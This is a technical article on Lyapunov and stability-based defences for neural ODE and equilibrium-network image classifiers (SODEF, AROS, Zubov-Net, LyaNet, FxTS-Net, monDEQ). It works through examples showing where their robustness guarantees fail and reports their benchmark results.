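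This test rejects many stable matrices. The matrix with rows (−1, 100) and (0, −1) is stable because both its eigenvalues are −1, but it fails the test because its first row isn't dominant. Rejecting this matrix is useful because a disturbance of 0.01 in its second coordinate pushes the first coordinate to 0.37 after one unit of time, before it decays. A classifier that reads its label at a fixed time could read it when the disturbance is largest. If J is constant and meets the row conditions, the largest coordinate of a disturbance shrinks from the start.

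### What the penalties leave unproved

Training can't impose the conditions directly, so Kang and colleagues minimise a loss. For each training image it is

classification loss + α₁‖f(z(0))‖ + α₂ exp(Σ J_ii) + α₃ exp(Σ (R_i − |J_ii|))

where R_i is the sum of |J_ij| over j ≠ i, and both sums run over all rows i. The weights are α₁ = 1 and α₂ = α₃ = 0.05. The exponentials keep the last two terms from falling without limit and swamping the rest.

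Summing over rows removes the guarantee, because a very negative row can offset a positive one. For example, the diagonal entries of diag(1, −5) sum to −4 and its dominance terms sum to −6, both negative as desired. But the matrix has the eigenvalue 1, so a disturbance in the first coordinate grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over an integration time of 5.

| Jacobian | exp(Σ J_ii) | exp(Σ (R_i − \|J_ii\|)) | Stable? |
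|---|---|---|---|
| diag(−1, −1) | 0.135 | 0.135 | Yes |
| diag(1, −5) | 0.018 | 0.002 | No |

Both penalties are lower for the unstable matrix than for the stable one. A large positive diagonal entry lowers the dominance term, because the term contains only the entry's absolute value. A small fix would be to apply the exponential to each row's J_ii + R_i and then sum the results. If that sum is below 1, every J_ii + R_i is negative and the matrix is stable.

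Averaging over the data leaves another gap, because a diagonal entry can be positive at some features and still meet the condition as stated. For example, an entry that is −3 at 90% of the features and +5 at the rest averages −2.2. The loss penalizes such outliers more heavily because it takes the exponential for each image separately. But with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the average exponential would have to fall below 1/50,000 to guarantee a negative sum at every training image, and even that would guarantee nothing about test images.

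Despite these gaps in the proof, trained networks may still be better than the loss requires. Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of J at the features. All of them had negative real parts in SODEF, while many had positive real parts in an ordinary neural ODE. This is good evidence that the penalties change the dynamics in the intended direction, at least at the plotted features.

Even a correct Jacobian at z(0) doesn't show that an equilibrium exists nearby, because the speed there is small and not zero. Consider the one-dimensional equation

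dz/dt = 0.01 · e^(−100z)

At z = 0 the speed is 0.01 and the derivative is −1, so all of SODEF's conditions hold for any speed limit above 0.01. But the right-hand side is never zero, so there is no equilibrium. The state follows z(t) = ln(1 + t)/100, which increases forever.

Proving that an equilibrium exists requires the row conditions to hold on a whole region. Consider the box of states whose coordinates each differ from the feature's by at most r, and suppose J_ii + R_i ≤ −m for every row throughout this box. If each component of f at the feature is smaller than m · r in absolute value, the flow points inward everywhere on the box's surface. The box then contains exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory that starts in the box converges to it. SODEF's penalties control f and J only at single points, so they provide neither m nor r.

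Kang and colleagues rely instead on the Hartman–Grobman theorem. If the Jacobian at an equilibrium has no eigenvalue with zero real part, the theorem matches trajectories in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium with those of the linearised system. It doesn't specify the size of the neighbourhood, and the matching can stretch distances. Kang and colleagues did not compute a region of attraction. They note that an exact bound on the tolerable perturbation is hard to obtain because it depends on the data and the trained weights.

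The penalties also conflict with the purpose of the layer because the integration time is finite. A low speed at the features means slow convergence, as with the small β in the construction with one attractor per class, unless the features already lie close to their equilibrium. The extractor can place them there by packing each class tightly, but then it does much of the grouping that the stable dynamics were meant to do.

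One version of SODEF has guaranteed stability, but it shows that such a guarantee can be of little use. In an additional experiment, Kang and colleagues used the linear dynamics f(z) = −CCᵀz, where C is a trained 10 × 10 matrix. If C has full rank, the origin attracts the entire state space. The classifier reached 91.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, although all ten classes share this one equilibrium. It can distinguish the classes only because integration stops before the states reach the equilibrium. Solving the linear equation up to time T multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, so an ordinary linear layer could compute the same function. If CCᵀ is a multiple of the identity, the layer shrinks the class scores and the disturbance by the same factor, so the label is the same as it would be without the layer.

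### ASODE: dynamics that change with time

SODEF uses the same f at every moment. ASODE, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, lets f change slowly with time, so an equilibrium x* must satisfy f(x*, t) = 0 at all times. According to Luo and colleagues, ASODE still treats every clean training sample as a stable equilibrium.

Time dependence makes stability harder to establish, because checking the eigenvalues at each moment is no longer enough. A standard example is the linear system dz/dt = A(t)z, where A(t) has the rows

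(−1 + 1.5 cos² t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t) and (−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5 sin² t)

The matrix's eigenvalues have real part −0.25 at every moment, yet the solution z(t) = e^(t/2) · (−cos t, sin t) grows without limit. The matrix turns fast enough to keep the state in directions along which it grows. If the matrix changes slowly enough, negative real parts bounded away from zero do imply stability, which explains the restriction to slow change. A certificate for such a network would therefore need to bound the matrix's rate of change as well as its eigenvalues.

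In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) compared ASODE with SODEF on a related task and found SODEF more robust. They took this as support for dynamics that don't depend on time, though the two methods also differ in other ways. They do not report a region of attraction for ASODE.

### AROS: equilibria for unfamiliar inputs

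The task in that comparison was out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an image belongs to the kinds a model was trained on. An attacker can try to make a familiar image look unfamiliar, or the reverse. Mirzaei and Mathis built a detector called AROS, designed to drive familiar and unfamiliar images to stable equilibria far from each other.

Mirzaei and Mathis first train a classifier on familiar images with adversarial training and keep its feature extractor. Next they fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draw samples from its low-probability regions. These samples stand in for the features of unfamiliar images, so the method needs no outside data. They then train an ODE layer with integration time 5 and a two-output final layer to separate real features from artificial ones, using SODEF's penalties and penalty weights. The final layer's two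 weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. Mirzaei and Mathis say that this maximises the distance between the two groups of equilibria, but by SODEF's bound, two vectors are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions.

As printed, one of the penalties in AROS has the wrong sign. It is exp(−Σ J_ii), where SODEF has exp(Σ J_ii), so it favours positive diagonal entries and hence instability. This is probably a misprint, because Mirzaei and Mathis write that they want the entries to be negative, and their plot of a trained model's eigenvalues shows the intended shift toward negative real parts. Even with the sign corrected, the penalties sum over rows as in SODEF, so they are small for the unstable matrix diag(1, −5).

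They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Their attacks targeted the whole pipeline and changed both kinds of image, by at most 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps from ten random starts. They also used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, without the ones that require more than two classes. Finally, they used a variant of AutoAttack that adapts its search to the defence.

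| Familiar / unfamiliar images | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Best earlier method under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet / Texture | 78.3% | 69.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 21.8% |

An earlier detector beat AROS under PGD, 85.1% to 82.4%, when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, was the unfamiliar one. Several detectors also did better than AROS on unaltered images. One of them averaged 93.4% across all the pairs, compared with 82.0% for AROS, but fell to 1.6% under attack.

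The most informative experiment removed one component at a time. On the CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100 pair, the full method had an AUROC of 80.1% under PGD. This fell to 17.6% without the stability penalties, even though the extractor still had adversarial training. It fell to 56.7% without adversarial training of the extractor, and to 67.3% with an ordinary final layer. The stability penalties made by far the largest difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether they removed the adversarial examples or only made them harder for PGD to find.

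There is reason to suspect that gradient masking makes these defenses look more robust than they are. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) reports that solvers with adaptive step sizes can mask gradients and make PGD fail, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) found SODEF less robust than the adversarially trained network underneath it. AROS's own tests are more reassuring. AutoAttack, which includes a method that uses no gradients, lowered the score only slightly further than PGD did. Mirzaei and Mathis also tried three attacks that compute altered images on other networks. At 16/255, these left AUROC between 82.3% and 84.7%, while PGD on AROS itself lowered it to 70.3%. If masking had weakened PGD, the images computed on other networks might well have lowered AUROC further than PGD did.

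None of this is a proof. The theorem in the AROS paper assumes that every clean instance is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, which is impossible for a continuum of instances. Under that assumption, there is some radius δ > 0 within which disturbances die out. Mirzaei and Mathis didn't compute δ or any region of attraction.

### Zubov-Net: learning the regions as well

In 2025 Luo and colleagues changed the goal from placing equilibria at the features to shaping the region that each class attracts. Their Zubov-Net builds on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function usually reveals only part of a region of attraction, but Zubov's theorem describes a function W whose set {W < 1} is the whole region. W is 0 at the equilibrium, rises to 1 at the region's boundary, and obeys

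dW/dt = −Φ(z) · (1 − W)

along every trajectory, where Φ is a chosen function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere.

Zubov-Net learns one such function per class and assigns each image to the class whose W is smallest at z(T). The same functions therefore define both the decision regions and the intended regions of attraction. During training, a consistency loss measures how far the dynamics depart from Zubov's equation, both at points along each image's trajectory and at points found by a five-step gradient search for large violations. Another loss pushes the regions of different classes apart.

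On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, Zubov-Net reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for SODEF with the same type of extractor. Its average accuracy over five attacks at two strengths was 6.2 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier stability method. The attacks were too weak for this lead to mean much. They ran for only ten steps, and an ordinary network with no defence kept 52.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 52.0% at 16/255. An effective attack would reduce such a network's accuracy to almost zero.

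Of the methods here, Zubov-Net comes closest to computing a region of attraction, but it doesn't prove one. Luo and colleagues show that the learned and true regions coincide if the consistency loss is zero at every state, but training only checks a sample of states. Their choice of W also rules out a loss of exactly zero when there are two or more classes. They set W = 1 − e^(−V), where V is finite at every state, so W never reaches 1 and the set {W < 1} is the entire state space for every class. But they prove that zero loss would make these sets disjoint. In practice, a level slightly below 1 can serve as the boundary of a candidate region for each class, which would still need to be verified.

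## Training the dynamics to move toward the correct class

SODEF's penalties shape the dynamics only at the features, where each trajectory starts. Other methods shape the dynamics along the whole trajectory. Their designers first choose or learn a function V that is low where the classifier gives the correct label, then train the dynamics f to make V decrease. Control engineers usually work in the opposite order, because the physics of their machine is fixed and they have to find a V that suits it. The dynamics of a neural ODE are trained, so its designer can choose a convenient V and fit the dynamics to it.

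### LyaNet: the classification loss as V

For LyaNet, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues chose the cross-entropy loss as V, which ordinary training minimises anyway. The image x drives the dynamics, every trajectory starts at z = 0, and the classifier reads the label at t = 1. For an image of class y, V(z) = −ln p(z), where p(z) is the probability that the output layer gives to y in state z. Training lowers the penalty

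max(0, ∇V(z) · f(z, x, t) + κV(z))

at sampled states and times, with a constant κ > 0. Since ∇V · f is dV/dt, the penalty is zero wherever V falls at a rate of at least κV. If it is zero all along a trajectory, then

d/dt (e^(κt) · V) = e^(κt) · (dV/dt + κV) ≤ 0

so e^(κt) · V never rises, and V(t) ≤ V(0) · e^(−κt).

Suppose ten classes start with equal probability, so V(0) = ln 10, or about 2.30. The predicted label is certainly correct once V is below ln 2, about 0.69, because y then has more than half the probability. If the penalty is zero and κ is above 1.2, V falls below that level by t = 1. With 100 classes, κ has to be above 1.9.

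This V never reaches zero, because no finite score gives a class a probability of exactly 1. To keep V falling as LyaNet's condition requires, the correct class's lead in score has to keep growing, by about κ per unit of time once V is small. The condition therefore pushes the state toward the correct class for a fixed period, but doesn't give it a stable equilibrium there.

V also depends on the true label, which is unknown at test time. The classifier then runs f without the label, and the bound holds for a new image only if f satisfies the condition for that image too. With equal starting probabilities, ten classes and κ above 1.2, an image can be misclassified at t = 1 only if the condition failed somewhere on its trajectory.

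### Which states to sample

LyaNet has two training algorithms. The Monte Carlo version randomly samples times, and states from a cube or ball around the origin, then evaluates the penalty at those states and times. It computes no trajectories, so it needs no differential equation solver during training and can process all samples in parallel. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found that 500 samples were enough for a 100-dimensional state.

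The error of a Monte Carlo average over N samples shrinks like 1/√N in any number of dimensions, so 500 samples can estimate the average penalty well. But they give almost no information about the worst violation, because they cover so little of the space. In 100 dimensions, even a grid with only two positions per coordinate has about 10³⁰ points.

The average is useful only if the samples resemble the states that trajectories visit. Every trajectory starts at the origin, but samples drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional cube around the origin rarely land near it. The inner cube with half the width contains only 2^(−n) of the volume, which is 0.1% in 10 dimensions and about 10⁻³⁰ in 100. In higher dimensions, LyaNet therefore draws each sample's distance from the origin uniformly, which puts many more samples close to it. With hundreds of thousands of dimensions even this fails, because a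 random direction is almost perpendicular to the path of any given trajectory, so the dynamics get hardly any training in the states that trajectories visit.

The path-integral version handles such large states by running the dynamics and taking its samples from the trajectory. It uses a discrete condition,

V(t_j) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(t_(j−1))

so each step has to remove at least a fraction κ of V. Every sample is relevant, but training now has to compute the trajectories, and nothing constrains f beside them. An altered image follows a slightly different trajectory, which may pass through states that training never sampled.

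In all six comparisons, LyaNet made fewer errors on unaltered test images than the same network with standard training. The continuous-in-depth network is a continuous version of a residual network with a very large state.

| Test error | Neural ODE | Same, with Monte Carlo LyaNet | Continuous-in-depth network | Same, with path-integral LyaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 8.66% | 7.90% | 7.67% | 7.18% |
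| CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 17.22% | 13.12% | 12.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.57% | 41.07% | 35.96% | 35.81% |

The gains are small. Each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so the path-integral version's advantage on them amounts to 13 and 15 images.

The effect on speed was clearer. On 512 CIFAR-100 test images the models classified correctly, the prediction loss fell much sooner with LyaNet than with standard training, in both architectures. A user could therefore stop the integration early and save computation. This shows the training changed the dynamics as intended, though only for images the models already got right.

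### FxTS-Net: arriving by a set time

Exponential decay never quite finishes, and it takes longer to reach a given level if V starts higher. Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FxTS-Net*, replaced it with fixed-time stability, which requires V to reach zero by a set time from any starting state. Their condition is

dV/dt ≤ −α₁ · V^(1+1/μ) − α₂ · V^(1−1/μ), with μ > 1

The α₁ term drives V down when it is large, and the α₂ term finishes the job when it is small. To derive the arrival time, let w = V^(1/μ). The condition becomes dw/dt ≤ −(α₁w² + α₂)/μ, so the time that w needs to fall from w₀ to 0 is at most

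μ · ∫ dw/(α₁w² + α₂), integrated from 0 to w₀

This integral is an arctangent divided by √(α₁α₂). An arctangent is always below π/2, so the time is below μπ/(2√(α₁α₂)) however large V is at the start. With the best settings in the paper, μ = 2, α₁ = 10 and α₂ = 1, the bound is 0.993, slightly less than the integration time of 1.

Here V is half the squared distance from the state z to a target z*, the state where the classification loss is lowest. Training estimates z* for each image by taking three gradient steps from the end of its trajectory. The method can therefore be used with any output layer, without showing that the loss itself behaves like a Lyapunov function.

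An ordinary network can't meet this condition exactly. Let r be the distance from z to z*, so that V = r²/2. V falls at a rate equal to r times the inward component of f, and with μ = 2 it must fall at a rate of at least α₂ · r/√2. The inward component must therefore be at least α₂/√2, about 0.71, at every state near the target. A continuous f can't do this, because its direction would have to reverse abruptly at z*. A larger μ removes the jump but still requires f to change infinitely fast at z*, while the paper's theory assumes networks with a finite Lipschitz constant. A trained network can still bring the state close enough to the target by t = 1 for a correct label, but it can't achieve zero loss throughout a neighbourhood of the target.

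Luo and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which also affects the path-integral version of LyaNet. If the condition holds only on the trajectories of unaltered training images, a small change to an input can move the state outside the set where it holds. They therefore perturb each image's features at random 102 times, by up to 1.2 times the length of the feature vector, and apply the penalty at five moments along each resulting trajectory. This applies the penalty to a random sample of the states around the original path.

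FxTS-Net's test error was 8.08% on Fashion-MNIST, 16.21% on CIFAR-10 and 39.07% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.12%, 17.53% and 40.48% for LyaNet. Tuning accounts for part of this lead. On CIFAR-10, six settings of μ, α₁ and α₂ with time bounds between 0.99 and 1.00 gave errors from 16.21% to 17.41%, and the comparison with LyaNet uses the best of the six.

### When regions of attraction and decision regions disagree

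In the Zubov-Net paper, Luo and colleagues attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in earlier methods to a mismatch between stable regions and decision boundaries. The one-neuron classifier can illustrate this mismatch. Its dynamics divide the states at 0, but suppose the final layer assigns class A only above 0.5. A state that starts at 0.1 is in class A's region of attraction and converges to the stable equilibrium near 0.96. However, it takes about two units of time to pass 0.5, so the final layer wrongly assigns class B if it is applied at t = 1.

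This diagnosis fits SODEF well, since its final layer separates directions while its penalties act on speeds and Jacobians. It fits LyaNet less well, because LyaNet's V comes from the output layer itself, so lowering V always moves the state toward the correct decision. The problem with LyaNet is that its designers fix in advance the region where V should decrease, whether or not the dynamics can satisfy the condition throughout it. Luo and colleagues also object to this, arguing that a fixed region will constrain the dynamics too much in some places and too little in others.

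Their remedy is to learn the regions together with the dynamics, using Zubov's theorem. To see where the theorem comes from, choose a function Φ that is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and give each state z the total

V(z) = ∫ Φ(z(t)) dt, integrated from 0 to infinity along the trajectory from z

Under mild conditions, the total is finite if the trajectory converges to the equilibrium and infinite if it does not. Near the boundary of the region of attraction, trajectories take longer and longer to reach the equilibrium, so V grows without limit. No finite level of V therefore marks the boundary. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, describe a family of transformations that solve this problem by squeezing V into the range from 0 to 1. Zubov-Net uses the simplest, W = 1 − e^(−V). The total still to come shrinks at the rate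 Φ as the state moves, so dV/dt = −Φ, and the chain rule gives Zubov's equation:

dW/dt = e^(−V) · dV/dt = −Φ · (1 − W)

The theorem also works in the other direction. If a continuous W rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the boundary of an open set and satisfies the equation inside, that set is exactly the region of attraction. (Φ and W must also stay clear of zero away from the equilibrium.)

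The equation dz/dt = −z + z³/r², whose Jacobian at 0 is the same for every r, makes a good test. Take W = z²/r². Then

dW/dt = (2z/r²) · (−z + z³/r²) = −(2z²/r²) · (1 − W)

which is Zubov's equation with Φ = 2z²/r². The set where W < 1 is the interval from −r to r, so W gives the exact region that the Jacobian test could not detect.

### How Zubov-Net learns its regions

Zubov-Net's function for class i is W_i = 1 − e^(−V_i), with a learned V_i. The probability of class i is proportional to 1/W_i(z(T)) − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues build V_i from a convex network g and the intended equilibrium c_i:

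V_i(z) = σ(g(z − c_i, c_i) − g(0, c_i)) + δ · ‖z − c_i‖²

Here σ is a convex, non-decreasing, non-negative function with σ(0) = 0, and δ is 0.5. V_i is therefore zero at c_i and positive everywhere else, whatever weights the network learns. g is convex in the state because the weights between its successive layers are non-negative and its activation functions are convex and non-decreasing. It also takes c_i as input, so one network serves all the classes. An attention mechanism uses c_i to compute how much weight to give each coordinate for that class. These attention weights sum to 1, which keeps the output of a deep network from exploding. On CIFAR-10, this design was 0.71 percentage points more accurate than using a separate convex network for each class.

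Every set where V_i is below some level is convex, which limits the shapes that the regions can take. If two regions of attraction are both convex and together fill the state space except for their common boundary, that boundary must be flat. Exact agreement between W and the dynamics would therefore require flat boundaries between classes, and any curved boundary in input space would have to come from the feature extractor, as with a linear final layer. To defend the design, Luo and colleagues prove that N random points in a cube with at least N + 1 dimensions can almost surely be enclosed in a convex region that excludes any finite number of other random points. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so this result would need at least 5,001 dimensions. Their bound for fewer dimensions is practically zero at 1,000. Trained features are also not uniform random points, so the theorem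 is little help in judging whether convex regions suit real data.

Training combines several losses:

- The consistency loss is the square of ∇W_i · f + Φ · (1 − W_i), where Φ is the squared distance to the equilibrium.
- The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which draws the end of the trajectory into the correct region.
- The separation loss raises W_k, for every other class k, at points on the boundary of class i's region.
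- An ordinary cross-entropy loss on an auxiliary linear layer guides the early stages of training, before the functions W_i can tell the classes apart. The rows of this layer also serve as the equilibria c_i.

To find boundary points, the algorithm searches along rays from c_i for the point where W_i reaches a chosen level. It steps outward, and when it overshoots, it reverses and halves the step. The search cannot get stuck because V_i is convex with its minimum at c_i, so it rises along every ray. Ten halvings narrow an interval about a thousandfold, and the computer can process all rays in parallel. The rays point toward the other classes' equilibria, with random variations, so they sample the boundary where two regions are most likely to meet and leave most other directions unexplored.

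Zubov-Net was the most accurate on unaltered images among the stability methods that Luo and colleagues compared, all of which used the same type of feature extractor.

| Accuracy | Neural ODE | LyaNet | FxTS-Net | SODEF | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.11% | 96.76% | 96.92% | 97.17% | 97.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.45% | 88.34% | 88.52% | 90.19% | 91.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.81% | 70.24% | 70.20% | 70.38% | 71.54% |
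| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 52.15% | 49.35% | 49.44% | 52.95% | 53.65% |

An ordinary neural ODE was slightly better on CIFAR-10. LyaNet and FxTS-Net did worse than the ordinary neural ODE on all four data sets, although each had outperformed it in its own paper. The optimiser, the training schedule and the network that computes f all differed, so the earlier gains in accuracy may not carry over to other setups.

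Zubov-Net's gains depend only modestly on matching the regions. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 91.05% without the consistency loss and 90.74% without the separation loss. Another experiment replaced Zubov's equation with an inequality that lets W fall faster. W then fell twice as fast on average along the trajectories, but accuracy dropped from 90.74% to 89.81% (both without the separation loss). As in the one-neuron classifier, stronger attraction did not improve the boundary's position.

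The extra losses lengthen each training epoch by about 38%, from 35.4 seconds for an ordinary neural ODE to 48.7. Classifying new images takes almost the same time with either model, because the classifier then needs only the trajectory and the values W_i.

### What a small loss leaves open

The guarantees for LyaNet and FxTS-Net, like Zubov-Net's, require the loss to be exactly zero at every relevant state, but training only makes it small at sampled states. A tiny violation between samples can prevent convergence. For example, if dz/dt = f(z) = −z on the interval from 0 to 1, with V = z² and κ = 1, then V falls at the rate 2V, twice as fast as required. Suppose f is changed near z = 0.5 so that it rises smoothly to 0 there and then returns to normal, violating the condition only on a stretch of width 0.001. Every trajectory that starts above 0.5, which is half the interval, then converges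 to 0.5 instead of the equilibrium at 0. The loss never exceeds 0.25, so its average over the interval is below 0.00025, and 500 uniform samples have about a 61% chance of missing the stretch entirely.

A bound on how fast the violation can change would exclude such narrow spikes. Suppose v(z) = ∇V · f + κV has Lipschitz constant L. If v = −m at a sample, then v stays negative within a distance of m/L. But the penalty, max(0, v), is already zero when m = 0, so zero penalty guarantees nothing beyond the sampled point. Designers can create a margin by training with a larger κ than they need. If they train with κ = 2 but need only κ = 1, every sample with zero penalty has a margin of at least V(z) for the weaker condition. They still have to place samples densely enough to cover the whole region, which takes too many samples in high dimensions.

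Choosing training samples more carefully helps, but does not replace a proof. Huang and colleagues trained a controller to keep a simulated segway within a safe set, and tested it from 1,000 starting states chosen to provoke failure. With ordinary Lyapunov training, 90.2% of the trajectories stayed in the set. When they concentrated the samples on the set's boundary, which a trajectory must cross to leave, all the trajectories stayed in it. They do not treat zero loss on finitely many samples as a certificate, and check the Lyapunov condition separately after training, as they do for image classifiers.

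With several classes, Zubov-Net's consistency loss can get close to zero but can't reach it. The state doesn't move at another class's equilibrium c_k, so the error in the equation for class i is Φ · e^(−V_i) at that point. This error is positive for every finite V_i but negligible once V_i reaches 10, and the separation loss tends to raise V_i at c_k. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the consistency loss levelled off at around 0.03.

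A simplified case with one class shows what an error of this size would allow. Let r be the distance to the equilibrium, and set V = r²/2 and Φ = r². If the squared error is at most 0.03, dW/dt differs from −r² · e^(−r²/2) by at most about 0.17. W is then certain to fall only where r² · e^(−r²/2) exceeds 0.17, which is for r between about 0.44 and 2.75. Closer in, the state may not converge to the equilibrium, and further out it may escape. A proof of this error bound for every state would still be useful, because any trajectory that started between these two radii would enter the ball of radius 0.44 and stay there. So the error doesn't have to be exactly zero, but it does have to be bounded at every state, and the 0.03 figure only summarizes sampled states.

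Luo and colleagues give a formula for a certified radius, but it assumes zero consistency loss, and they report no certified accuracy for any data set.

Work on physical control systems has gone further with the same theorem. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. For a cart balancing a pole, the region of attraction they found filled less than 1% of the training domain, so random samples would almost all have missed it. They used gradient searches to find some states inside the current estimate of the region and others near W = 1. They also enlarged the domain whenever converging trajectories left it. After this stage, almost every trajectory that started in the estimated region converged. They did not count this as a guarantee, so they then searched for states where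 the Lyapunov function failed to decrease, retrained on those states, and passed the result to a formal verifier.

Their regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Their check leaves out a small set around the equilibrium, where the learned function isn't exactly zero and some violations are unavoidable. In many of Liu and colleagues' examples, the largest level of W that they could verify was well below the theoretical value of 1, so the proven region was smaller than the one the network had learned.

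## Designing networks with a guaranteed stable equilibrium

Training penalties can't rule out violations of a stability condition, because training only makes the violations small at the states it samples. A designer can avoid this problem by parameterizing the weights so that any parameter values satisfy the condition. Training then searches only among stable networks. Researchers have mostly done this for deep equilibrium models, whose output is a fixed point by definition.

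### How an unrestricted equilibrium model can fail

A deep equilibrium model solves z* = g(z*, x) for a single layer g, so it acts like an infinitely deep network whose layers share their weights. A solver usually starts from z = 0 and either applies g repeatedly or uses a faster root-finding method, such as Broyden's. Training needs little memory because one can compute the gradient at z* without storing the solver's intermediate states.

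Nothing in this definition ensures that z* exists, that it is unique or that nearby states approach it. A model with one neuron, z = ReLU(wz + x), can fail in all three ways:

- With w = 2 and x = 1, there is no fixed point. The layer turns any z ≥ 0 into 2z + 1, which is larger than z, so repeated application makes the state grow forever.
- With w = 2 and x = −1, both 0 and 1 are fixed points. Starting from 0.9, repeated application leads to 0, and starting from 1.1 it leads to infinity, so the fixed point at 1 is unstable.
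- With w = −3 and x = 4, the only fixed point is 1, but repeated application from 1.1 gives 0.7, 1.9, 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on.

The first two cases have the same weight, so a change in the input alone can remove the model's output.

Larger models fail in practice too. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) reports that unrestricted equilibrium models trained on CIFAR-10 all diverged within a few epochs, even with 300 iterations of Broyden's method per solution. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) reduces such instability by penalising the Jacobian at the fixed point. Like SODEF's penalties, this encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it.

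### Monotone networks

Winston and Kolter's own model, the monotone operator equilibrium network or monDEQ, solves

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), with W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

The designer chooses the margin m > 0, and training can give the matrices A and B any values. For every vector v, this form of W ensures that

v · Wv = (1 − m)‖v‖² − ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖²

since v · Bv and v · Bᵀv are equal and cancel. The layer can therefore never feed a displacement back to itself at full strength. Every W that satisfies this inequality can be written in the same form, so the formula excludes no matrix that meets the condition.

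A short calculation gives both uniqueness and a bound on sensitivity. Suppose two inputs differ by Δx and have fixed points that differ by Δz. The numbers entering the ReLU then differ by Δv = WΔz + UΔx. In each coordinate, ReLU never reverses a difference or enlarges it, so ‖Δz‖² ≤ Δz · Δv. Inserting Δv gives

‖Δz‖² ≤ (1 − m)‖Δz‖² + ‖U‖ · ‖Δx‖ · ‖Δz‖

and therefore

‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) · ‖Δx‖

If the inputs are equal, Δz must be zero, so an input can't have two fixed points. If the inputs differ, the fixed point moves at most ‖U‖/m times as far as the input.

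To show that a fixed point exists, one can use a damped iteration that moves only part of the way at each step:

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b))

The iteration has the same fixed points as the original layer. Let L be the norm of I − W. Each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most √(1 − 2αm + α²L²), which is less than 1 when 0 < α < 2m/L². Repeated steps then converge to a single fixed point from any starting state, so its region of attraction is the whole state space. The distance to that point is a Lyapunov function for the iteration.

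In the one-neuron model, the condition is simply w ≤ 1 − m, which rules out w = 2. It allows w = −3, with m = 4, and the damped iteration then works for any α below 0.5. With x = 4 and α = 0.25, it reaches the fixed point from 1.1 in one step. For any w below 1, a neuron with input weight u has the fixed point

z* = ReLU(ux)/(1 − w)

The neuron's sensitivity to x is |u|/(1 − w), which equals the general bound when m = 1 − w. With w = 0.99 and u = 1, it is stable but magnifies a change in the input by a factor of 100.

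A larger margin lowers this sensitivity but doesn't necessarily make the label harder to overturn. Changing w from 0 to −1 halves z*. If the final layer only multiplies z* by fixed weights, this also halves the correct class's lead in score, and the input change needed to overturn the label stays the same.

The image sets the location of the equilibrium, so a single attractor doesn't erase the information about the class.

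A solution that is guaranteed to exist can still take many steps to compute. With the best choice of α, the error bound for the damped iteration shrinks by a factor of √(1 − m²/L²) per step. If L is ten times m, a thousandfold reduction could take almost 1,400 steps. Winston and Kolter observed that L grew during training. They used a faster method, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for every α > 0 but needs the inverse of a matrix containing W. For convolutional layers, they computed this inverse with Fourier transforms. The choice of solver matters because networks with the monotone form of W still diverged in training when Broyden's method was used.

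A monDEQ with about 170,000 parameters reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1.4 hours of training, while a neural ODE reached 55.3% after 4.4 hours. A monDEQ with a million parameters reached 89.0% after 16 hours of training with data augmentation.

### Choosing the sensitivity in advance

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, found a weaker condition that still guarantees a unique fixed point. It measures each coordinate of the state on its own scale. There must be a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries for which

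2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ

is positive definite, meaning that v · Mv > 0 for this matrix M and every nonzero v. The monotone condition is the special case where Λ is the identity.

Take W with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). The second neuron does not depend on the state, and the first receives three times the second's output, so this is an ordinary two-layer network with one fixed point. W violates the monotone condition for every m > 0, but Λ = diag(1, 3) satisfies the weaker condition.

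Revay and colleagues also showed that these networks correspond to the neural ODE

dv/dt = −v + W · ReLU(v) + Ux + b

in which any two trajectories with the same input approach each other exponentially. Each image therefore has one exponentially stable equilibrium that attracts every state.

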